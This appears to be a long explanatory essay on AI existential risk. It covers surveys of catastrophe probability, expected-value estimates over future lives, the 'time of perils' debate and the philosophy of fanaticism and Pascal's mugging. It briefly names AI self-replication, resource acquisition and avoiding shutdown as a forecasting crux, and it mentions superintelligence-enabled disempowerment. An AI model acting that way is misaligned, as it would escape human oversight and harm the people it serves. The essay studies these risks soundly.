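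The estimate for inventions depends on how one counts them. No invention has caused human extinction, but that does not make the risk zero. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior, called Beta(0.5, 0.5), that adds half an extinction to the record. After n harmless inventions, the estimated risk for the next is

0.5 / (n + 1)

His lowest figure, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.3%, to about seven. Grouping inventions into broad categories leaves fewer cases and so raises the estimate. Even 81 cases are weak evidence of safety, because if each had carried a 5.5% risk, there would still have been a 1% chance of surviving them all.

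Critics of the method call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep replying with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that knowing which one a high or low estimate depends on is useful. A high estimate has to rely on the effect of humans on animals. Most of his classes do not support a risk above 50%. But even a risk of one in 10,000 is far above the one in ten billion that Gregory Lewis gave as an example of a truly negligible chance.

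Freitas-Groff also estimates how much of humanity's resources AGI would come to control, and gets averages of 16% to 26%. People who count a permanent loss of power as a catastrophe will therefore give higher probabilities than people who count only extinction, even if they agree about what will happen.

### What surveys find

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% a year earlier. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more.

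Only about 10% of the nearly 20,000 people invited took part, and the answers may depend on the wording. Critics object in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction at all encourages people to take it seriously. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. But in the latest survey, researchers gave a median date of 2042 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for when every occupation could be automated. Since wording shifted the date by 56 years, it can probably affect probability estimates too.

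The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, most recently had its panel of AI experts estimate the chance that AI kills more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or exceeds the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the medians are 5% and 10%.

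The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In its 2022 tournament, described by Hadshar, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while experts put it at 12%. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts for a smaller disaster. In 2026, their median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts.

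Other recent surveys use lower thresholds than a tenth of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of leading, by 2030, to a catastrophic outcome such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on national security, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million or more people by 2050.

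These figures cannot be used directly in an estimate of one person's risk of dying. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10% of people at random, a 10% chance of that catastrophe would give each person a 1% chance of dying in it. Disempowerment might not kill anyone.

Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Several people at these companies gave higher figures in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, and Irving said about half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown,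 according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

People who speak publicly about extinction are not a random sample. Irving and Nanda appeared in an interview series by Palisade Research, which says it recruited through its own contacts and ended up with too many people from safety teams. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it started. That is about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The two groups were asked slightly different questions, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

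*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among researchers. Such agreement can also mislead, because developers train these models on much of the same text, including the earlier surveys, so their answers are not independent.

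A low forecast may also assume that governments will act. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that it would then be a mistake to use the forecast to argue against regulation.

### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk (nine superforecasters and two AI experts) and 11 people worried about it (all experts). The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 of 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worriers. Only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years counted as an existential catastrophe. When the researchers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

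The participants discussed each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point on average.

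The groups differed more about the long term and about what counts as good evidence than about the next few years. Neither their short-term expectations nor a failure to understand each other seemed to explain the disagreement. The worriers were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments predict the future well. This resembles the choice between a chain of probabilities and a reference class.

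The gap was much smaller for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the worriers gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon things could go wrong, and whether people would have time to respond.

Track records have not settled the disagreement between superforecasters and experts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament that had come due by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Even perfect accuracy on such questions would be weak evidence that a group can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

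Individual experts are unsure too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions about AI, roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How much the probability of catastrophe matters

As in the personal estimates above, the assumed lifespan matters far more than the probability of catastrophe. The table shows the expected years if everyone who avoids a catastrophe gets the long life.

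| Catastrophe probability | Life of 1,400 years | Life of a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,260 | 900 million |
| 90% | 140 | 100 million |
| 99.9% | 1.4 | 1 million |

Raising the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 90% divides the expected value by nine, because the chance of avoiding it falls from 90% to 10%. Lengthening survivors' lives from 1,400 to a billion years multiplies the expected value by about 700,000. Someone who shared Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate of the risk but expected survivors to live a billion years would get almost 800 times as many expected years as someone who put the risk at 10% and the lifespan at 1,400 years.

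The probability of catastrophe matters more when the possible gain is small. Bostrom's baseline is 40 remaining years of life. Compared with that, a transition that offers 60 years stops being worthwhile when the risk exceeds one in three, while a transition that offers 1,400 years stops being worthwhile only when the risk exceeds 97%.

The choice of average also matters more to someone working to prevent a catastrophe. In the example with three forecasters, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 82% under the arithmetic mean and 97% under the geometric mean of probabilities, so the choice hardly changes the value of success. But the chance of catastrophe is 18% under the first and 3% under the second, so a project that removes a fixed share of the risk has six times the benefit under the arithmetic mean.

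The probability of catastrophe and the size of the benefits are not independent, either. Another of Hanania's readers argued that an AI able to cure every disease is also more likely to be able to kill everyone, and that much of the probability of survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes that powerful. The institute's experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An estimate that combines the 2% with a lifespan of a billion years uses the risk from the slow scenario but assumes benefits from the rapid one.

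## Estimates for the whole future of humanity

The estimates so far count only what happens to people alive today. That fits a person-affecting view, on which only effects on people who already exist matter. An impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist, so it replaces one person's lifespan with the number and quality of all future lives. If P(t) is the chance that humanity survives to century t, N(t) the number of people who would then live in that century, and Q(t) the average value of their lives, the expected value of the future is

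V = P(1)N(1)Q(1) + P(2)N(2)Q(2) + P(3)N(3)Q(3) + …

How bad extinction would be depends on whether future people count. Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste* that if existing people can expect only ordinary lifespans, each would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. For the six billion people then alive, the total would be 240 billion years, a disaster he compares with world poverty, hunger and disease. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes everyone who would have lived later, which is 100 trillion people by a cautious estimate.

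### How the large numbers arise

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates the number of future lives by multiplying the number of centuries humanity will last by the number of people who live in each. He first assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. Judging by the age of our species and the lifespans of similar ones, he expects it to last about another million years. At 11 billion lives per century, the United Nations' projected population for 2100, that makes about 10^14 (100 trillion) lives, a thousand times as many as there have been so far. Humanity might destroy itself much sooner, but Newberry argues that this could at most reduce the total to zero, whereas better protection could let humanity survive for hundreds of millions of years longer.

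Settling space increases both numbers. The Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, which Newberry estimates could support 2 × 10^19 people per century. At that rate, the Solar System would support roughly 10^27 lives over 2.5 billion years. Digital minds, or conscious beings that run on computers, might need much less energy each. Newberry divides 1% of the Sun's output by 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, and estimates that around 10^23 digital minds could exist at once.

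| Region settled | Biological lives | Lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All galaxies within reach | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry's figure of 10^25 biological people per century in the Milky Way appears to be too low. He says he multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, which is at least 100 billion. That gives about 10^30 people per century, so the total should be nearer 10^41 than 10^36. This apparent error, a factor of 100,000, makes no practical difference because people draw the same conclusions from much smaller numbers.

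Bostrom starts from computing power instead. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and running a human mind might take 10^17. All the stars together could therefore run 10^38 minds at once, so each century of delay in settling them means about 10^38 fewer lives. If each star supported ten billion biological people instead, the figure would be 10^23.

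Nobody knows whether a digital mind would be conscious. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that leading theories of mind allow it, and that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither digital minds nor space settlement will ever happen. They calculate that even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people adds 10^32 expected lives, so the largest scenarios dominate this average too.

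To avoid relying on such scenarios alone, they use a main estimate of 10^24 future lives and two lower ones of 10^18 and 10^14. The lowest requires neither space settlement nor digital minds. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper calculates that a 0.1% chance that humanity survives another billion years on Earth, at ten billion lives per century, is enough to give 10^14 lives.

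### Why a small reduction in risk could outweigh almost everything else

The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones and are worth living on average. It also assumes that people today can lower the risk of extinction, and that if they succeed, humanity will probably last a long time. The last assumption, which the next section examines, is that expected value should guide action even when the chance of making a difference is tiny. The value of lowering the risk is then the reduction in probability multiplied by the number of future lives. Lowering it by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives if there would be 10^14 future lives, and 10^16 lives if there would be 10^24.

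The assumption that the effects will last needs defending, because the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and MacAskill call a state of the world persistent if the world, once in it, tends to stay there for a very long time. Extinction is persistent, and they argue that humanity's survival is too. If so, changing the probability of extinction has lasting effects.

They then estimate how many lives $100 would save or add. For comparison, $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives.

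| Use of $100 | If 10^24 future lives | If 10^18 | If 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health care against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest estimate, only the work on AI beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is well below the survey medians in the previous section. But they also assume that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, and they acknowledge that no hard data support such a figure. AI work would still match bednets on the lowest estimate if that guess were 4,000 times too high.

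### What delay costs

Bostrom argues that reducing extinction risk matters far more than colonizing space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future, while one percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. He concludes that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

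This counts only the lost time, but humanity also faces other dangers while it waits. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry a one in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe per century. At that rate, waiting about 10,000 years adds one percentage point of risk. If engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers bring the total to 1% per century, waiting one century adds the same amount.

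The argument still favours safety for delays of a few years. McAleese guesses that each year of research lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, so a delay is worthwhile unless it raises other risks by more than that. He calls his estimates very uncertain. On a person-affecting view, delay is much more harmful, because people alive today die while waiting for superintelligence.

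### If the danger never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction is likely should put less value on preventing it. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extends models by Ord and Tom Adamczewski, and a longer paper, *High risk, low reward*, contains the proofs.

Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century, and every century that humanity survives has the same value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected number of centuries is

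(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries. At 0.1%, it can expect 999.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot affect later risk. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus an expected (1 − r)/r later ones, which add up to 1/r. The benefit in centuries is therefore

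fr × 1/r = f

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more risk, but there is less expected future to save, and the two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only one century. An effort that removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a point is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2% but six months when it is 20%.

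Lowering the risk in every future century does not help much either. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently reducing it by one-tenth adds a little over half a century to humanity's expected future.

The result changes if later centuries are worth more. The paper considers value that grows with the square of time, or with its cube, as it might if people settled space in all directions at a constant speed. At 20% risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century under quadratic growth and 60.5 times under cubic growth. At 0.2% risk, these figures rise to about 50,000 and 75 million. Higher risk still makes the work less valuable, but its value is no longer always small.

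An early jump in population is a bigger problem for Thorstad's objection. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century, but after ten centuries humanity fills the Solar System and has two billion times as many people per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 21 million present centuries. If the jump comes after 100 centuries, it adds only about 0.04 present centuries, because humanity has one chance in five billion of lasting that long. The objection therefore depends on how soon people could settle space, as well as on the risk staying high.

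### If the danger is high now and low later

The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. If the risk is r for N centuries and then falls permanently to s, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

f[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − s)/s

centuries. The first part is always less than one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by its expected length. The table shows the benefit, in centuries, of removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

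| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period must be short. *High risk, low reward* compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

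The later risk must also be extremely low. Humanity would need a risk of about one in 25 million per century to expect to survive for the 2.5 billion years in Newberry's estimate for the Solar System. Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters alone is 2,500 times as high.

Thorstad finds the non-AI arguments for such a fall in risk too weak. People may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would make them thousands of times safer. Richer societies may spend more on safety, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model predicts, but countries tend to underfund protection that benefits everyone. Safety technology can be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids could also send one towards Earth. Settling other planets would protect people from natural disasters, but it might not protect them from a hostile superintelligence, and Ord attributes most of the risk to human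 activity.

*High risk, low reward* leaves the argument from AI aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence would by definition not be a danger itself, and would be powerful enough to remove all other dangers. This definition does not show that the conditions for ending the time of perils will be met. Such a system must arrive within a few centuries without causing a catastrophe, and it and its successors must then stay safe for millions of years. The system or the people controlling it must also be willing and able to stop wars, engineered diseases and rival AI systems wherever people live.

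However, the argument from AI can have a large effect even if it is probably wrong. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in 25 million after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 4,000 centuries. The benefit drops below one century only if the chance of such a fall is less than about one in 400,000.

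Defenders of Thorstad's position can answer that giving even a 1% chance to a lasting fall in risk needs evidence, because few quantities rise, fall almost to zero and stay there for millions of years. But the claim that risk will stay at 20% per century forever also needs evidence. If risk had always been that high, humans would almost certainly not have survived the past 2,000 centuries.

### Where the saved probability goes

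Another objection is that preventing extinction does not raise the expected number of future lives in proportion, even if that number is astronomical. Preventing extinction makes the worst futures less likely, so some other futures must become more likely. These may be only slightly better, such as futures in which humanity dies out a little later.

Suppose the number of future lives is log-uniform between 1 and 10^40, so that every order of magnitude is equally likely. The average is about 10^38, and futures with more than 10^39 lives account for 90% of it. If an action shifts a one-in-a-million probability away from futures with fewer than 10^10 lives, its value depends on which futures become more likely instead.

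| Where the probability goes | Expected lives gained |
|---|---|
| Only to futures with 10^10 to 10^11 lives | 39,000 |
| To all larger futures, with a tenth as much for each tenfold increase in lives | 1.1 million |
| To all larger futures, with half as much for each tenfold increase | 4.5 × 10^24 |
| Equally to every larger order of magnitude | 1.4 × 10^32 |

The objection therefore holds only if the added probability falls about as fast as the number of lives rises. If it falls more slowly, for example by half at each step, the gain is still astronomical.

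One argument for a fast decline is that the measurable effects of most interventions, including those in global health, seem to disappear within decades or at most a few centuries. But preventing extinction may be different. Suppose a healthy 22-year-old is stranded on an island and can leave only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. If she reaches port, she can expect to live for decades. If the danger to humanity is like the raft journey, any reduction in the probability of extinction is spread across all the futures that survivors could normally expect.

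Much of the probability taken from extinction can go to the largest futures only if later risks are low, whatever nearly caused extinction does not permanently weaken humanity, and the means of preventing extinction do not rule out the best futures. The 22-year-old, for example, might wait safely for a ship but suffer lasting damage to their health. Supporters of the astronomical argument need to defend these conditions, but the objection is too strong if it assumes that probability can move only to slightly better futures.

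Someone could accept Thorstad's objection without accepting this one. In his model, a humanity saved from extinction has the same prospects as one that would have survived anyway, but those prospects are poor because the danger continues.

### How much surviving futures differ in value

Survival does not guarantee a good future. MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) distinguishes making survival more likely from making the future better if humanity survives, which he calls "flourishing". In this distinction, failing to survive means anything, including extinction, that soon locks in a future of almost no value (Forethought, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*).

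*Introducing Better Futures* gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and the future if humanity survives is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 2% of the best future's value in expectation. Keeping the chance of survival at 80% but making the future as good as feasible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill says the example is close to his own views.

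The 10% figure rests on a philosophical argument. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the best future may be a very narrow target that people fail to identify or do not care enough to reach. The summary also reports that MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his position, since it is much less clear how anyone could improve flourishing. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) conclude only that the two kinds of work have comparable priority, despite the much larger potential gain from flourishing.

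If surviving futures are on average a tenth as good as the best one, the astronomical figures fall by only a factor of ten. If their average value is negative, preventing extinction does harm, and the harm grows with the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill describe how this could happen if a dictator gave a superintelligence his own goals and left it in control of a large civilisation that spreads through space. The stability that would keep extinction risk low for millions of years could also keep such a regime in power.

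## Whether tiny probabilities should be allowed to decide

The case for reducing extinction risk assumes that an enormous number of lives can make up for a tiny chance of saving them. Some personal estimates assume the same about extremely long lifespans. Nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs of this kind, but philosophers disagree about whether there should be a limit.

### What fanaticism means

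Fanaticism is the view that no probability above zero is too small to decide a choice if the possible payoff is large enough. In *In defence of fanaticism*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson (2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a chance ε of V, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Someone who accepts this about lifespans should give up 40 certain years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life, even though they will almost certainly die at once.

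*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) adds a version for losses, in which accepting any certain loss is better than running a tiny risk of a large enough one. Some definitions, like the one in *Against being fanatical* (Birnbaum, 2025), also cover infinite rewards.

Caring about ordinary small risks is not fanatical. Russell describes a woman with a cough that is probably an allergy but could be Covid, who misses her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather, although this will probably achieve nothing. A summary from the Global Priorities Institute points out that it would be unreasonably timid to run out of toilet paper rather than risk being killed by a car on the way to the shops. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still take precautions against a risk of one in 1,000. They only have to believe that at some probability, perhaps one in 10^30, no reward is large enough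 to justify giving up some certain good.

Yudkowsky introduced Pascal's mugging in a 2007 blog post, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill more people than ordinary notation can express. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and promises a reward the next day. Pascal doubts him, and the mugger keeps raising the offer until he promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance of receiving them at one in 10 quadrillion, which gives 100 expected days, so he hands over the wallet. Wilkinson reads the story as an attempt to show that fanaticism leads to absurd choices.

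Not every defender of fanaticism agrees that Pascal must pay the mugger. In an online discussion, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one defender accepted Pascal's original wager on God in the moral case. They suspected that a better rule for dealing with strategic opponents would defeat the mugger, but had no concrete proposal. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) argues that many other possible muggers could cancel out this one's offer.

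The St Petersburg game leads to a similar problem without a mugger. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, you live another 2^n years. Each possible result adds one year to the average, because its probability is 1/2^n:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The average number of years is infinite, so someone who cares only about expected years should give up any finite life to play, even though they have a 97% chance of living 32 years or less. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a version in which the coin creates happy lives. By the same reasoning, creating such a coin would be better than donating to a charity, however many lives the charity would save.

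### The step-by-step argument

The main argument for fanaticism rests on two claims, both weaker than the claim that people should maximise expected value. The first is that a slightly smaller probability of a much larger good is always an improvement. The second is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells the story of a dying person who has a ticket from God for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9% of the time, then for one that is good for a hundred years and is slightly less reliable, and so on. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

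The table shows a similar chain that starts with a certain 40 years of life. Each swap makes the life ten times as long and multiplies its probability by 0.99. If the ticket fails, the person dies at once.

| Swaps | Years of life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 1 | 400 | 99% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 98% |
| 10 | 400 billion | 90% |
| 100 | 4 × 10^101 | 37% |
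| 1,000 | 4 × 10^1001 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2,062 | 4 × 10^2063 | 1 in a billion |

Anyone who accepts transitivity and thinks every swap is an improvement must prefer the last ticket to 40 certain years of life. The same argument works with a longer starting life or a smaller final probability, so it leads to fanaticism in general.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

Beckstead and Thomas conclude that you can respond in only three ways. You can be reckless, which is almost the same as fanatical, and prefer the last ticket to the first. You can be timid and refuse one of the swaps, however much longer the new life would be. Or you can reject transitivity and approve of every swap while still preferring the first ticket to the last.

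Rejecting transitivity has an obvious drawback. A person who prefers the first ticket to the last would pay to swap back, and could then start the chain again. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this response, but they say it would be fair to become more confident in it, because their new objections apply only to recklessness and timidity.

Timidity seems less reasonable when applied to particular cases. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person thinks a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number would be no better. The raffle is then changed so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the rare one to 998, and so on. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every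 change is an improvement, then by transitivity the final raffle is better than the original. The timid person denies this, so they must reject at least one of the changes, even though each makes the usual win ten times as large and reduces the rare, smaller win by only one life.

Beckstead and Thomas also object to the extreme caution that timidity seems to require. Suppose a person is timid because the value of extra life has an upper limit, and 10 billion happy years come extremely close to it. A coin then decides between a very long life and a short period of misery:

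| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

This person should choose A, because the extra second of misery matters more than the other 70 orders of magnitude. This choice involves no tiny probabilities, so the limit also affects ordinary decisions. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to defend, since an extra year of suffering seems no less bad when many others came before it.

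Timid people may still have to take long shots. A utopia's historians might be almost sure that the past was just as good. If value has an upper limit, such a world is already close to it, so helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. It could then be better to help a few people in a way that works only if a wild conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

Recklessness has different problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person can construct a version of the St Petersburg game without relying on expected value. The person chooses a reward so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than some starting reward, then one so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the previous reward, and so on. A game that offers all of these chances is better than any reward it could give. Whatever the person wins, they will want to exchange it for another turn.

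Reckless people must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future in which infinite value is impossible and our descendants are nearly certain of this. They could build a utopia, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly all their resources searching for infinite value instead. Recklessness might change our choices less today, because helping civilisation flourish may also be the best way to reach any infinite reward. But the reasons for ordinary choices would still be strange. The main reason to avoid smoking might be to improve the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

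Someone who is unsure whether recklessness is correct may not be able to avoid it. If a person deals with uncertainty about values by averaging, and takes every theory they find at all plausible into account, their overall scale of value is a weighted sum:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Here each u is one theory's scale and each α is a positive weight. If any scale has no upper limit, the sum has none either, however small that scale's weight. Gooen's revised estimate had the same weakness, because nearly all of it came from a 1% chance that discounting is a mistake. Beckstead and Thomas note that this result could instead be a reason not to average over theories, and that some philosophers would follow the theory they find most likely.

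### Changing the scale, distant galaxies and ancient history

Wilkinson admits that refusing one swap in the chain may seem a minor drawback if it avoids fanaticism, so he offers further arguments. First, he argues that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when the value of every outcome doubles.

Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough reward could be better than one certain unit of value, but that no reward at those odds could be better than 40 certain units. Multiplying every reward by 40 then reverses their preference, although the structure of the choice is the same. They could avoid this by holding that a one-in-a-billion chance is never better than a certain good, however small. But then, at some probability, an astronomical reward must be no better than a trivial reward at an only very slightly higher probability.

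This argument is about moral value, where by definition every unit counts equally. It is less convincing for years of life, because a person can reasonably value their ten-thousandth year less than the coming year.

Another argument is that events beyond our influence should not affect what we ought to do. Beckstead and Thomas use the example of a distant galaxy, and Russell gives a simple proof based on the same idea. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a 25% chance of saving five. A distant galaxy is equally likely to contain zero, one, two or three happy people, and it contains none exactly when your gamble succeeds.

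| | Gamble succeeds (25%) | Fails (25%) | Fails (25%) | Fails (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total if you save one life for certain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if you gamble | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The possible totals are 1, 2, 3 and 4 if you play safe, and 1, 2, 3 and 5 if you gamble, all equally likely. The gamble is clearly better once the distant people are counted. If the distant people should make no difference to your choice, the gamble must also be better without them. By the same reasoning, with a billion equally likely cases instead of four, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion and one lives is better than saving one life for certain.

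Wilkinson's last argument replaces the distant galaxy with the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is very uncertain. If fanaticism is false, some risky option is no better than a safe one, whatever historians might discover about the valley. Yet while the valley's history remains unknown, uncertainty about how much good and bad happened there can make the risky option better overall. You would then have to choose the risky option while knowing that any discovery would make you stop preferring it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

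Russell replies that the principles behind both arguments also cause problems for fanaticism. Call the St Petersburg game W, and let X and Y be games with the same probabilities in which each outcome yields one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is better than either. If what happens far away doesn't matter, then W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

But Russell links the games with one extra coin toss. On heads, X yields one life and Y yields twice the result of W, minus one. On tails, X and Y swap results. Each game keeps its original probabilities, yet X and Y together always yield exactly twice the result of W, so the two pairs are equally good. The principle that distant events don't matter therefore cannot hold for every gamble, at least if only the total number of happy lives counts.

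The argument about the Indus Valley has the same problem. It assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, then it is no better now. Fanaticism contradicts this assumption because it allows games that are better than every one of their possible results.

If both principles are restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes, they no longer contradict fanaticism, and the argument about distant galaxies still works. But as far as Russell can see, any good reason to trust the restricted principle also supports the general one. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he calls every consistent view strange. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson answers that the argument remains compelling and that its premises can be defended.

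### The case against fanaticism

Most people reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson thinks this intuition is weak evidence, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million. These results are good reasons to distrust intuitions that ignore a 1% risk, but they do not show that a one-in-10^30 chance deserves its full weight.

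The philosopher Bradley Monton argues against letting tiny probabilities decide, because people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, because gains and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-billion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson finds this persuasive for choices about one's own life but much less so for morality, because the state of the world depends on the choices of countless people, and if enough of them take long shots, some will eventually succeed.

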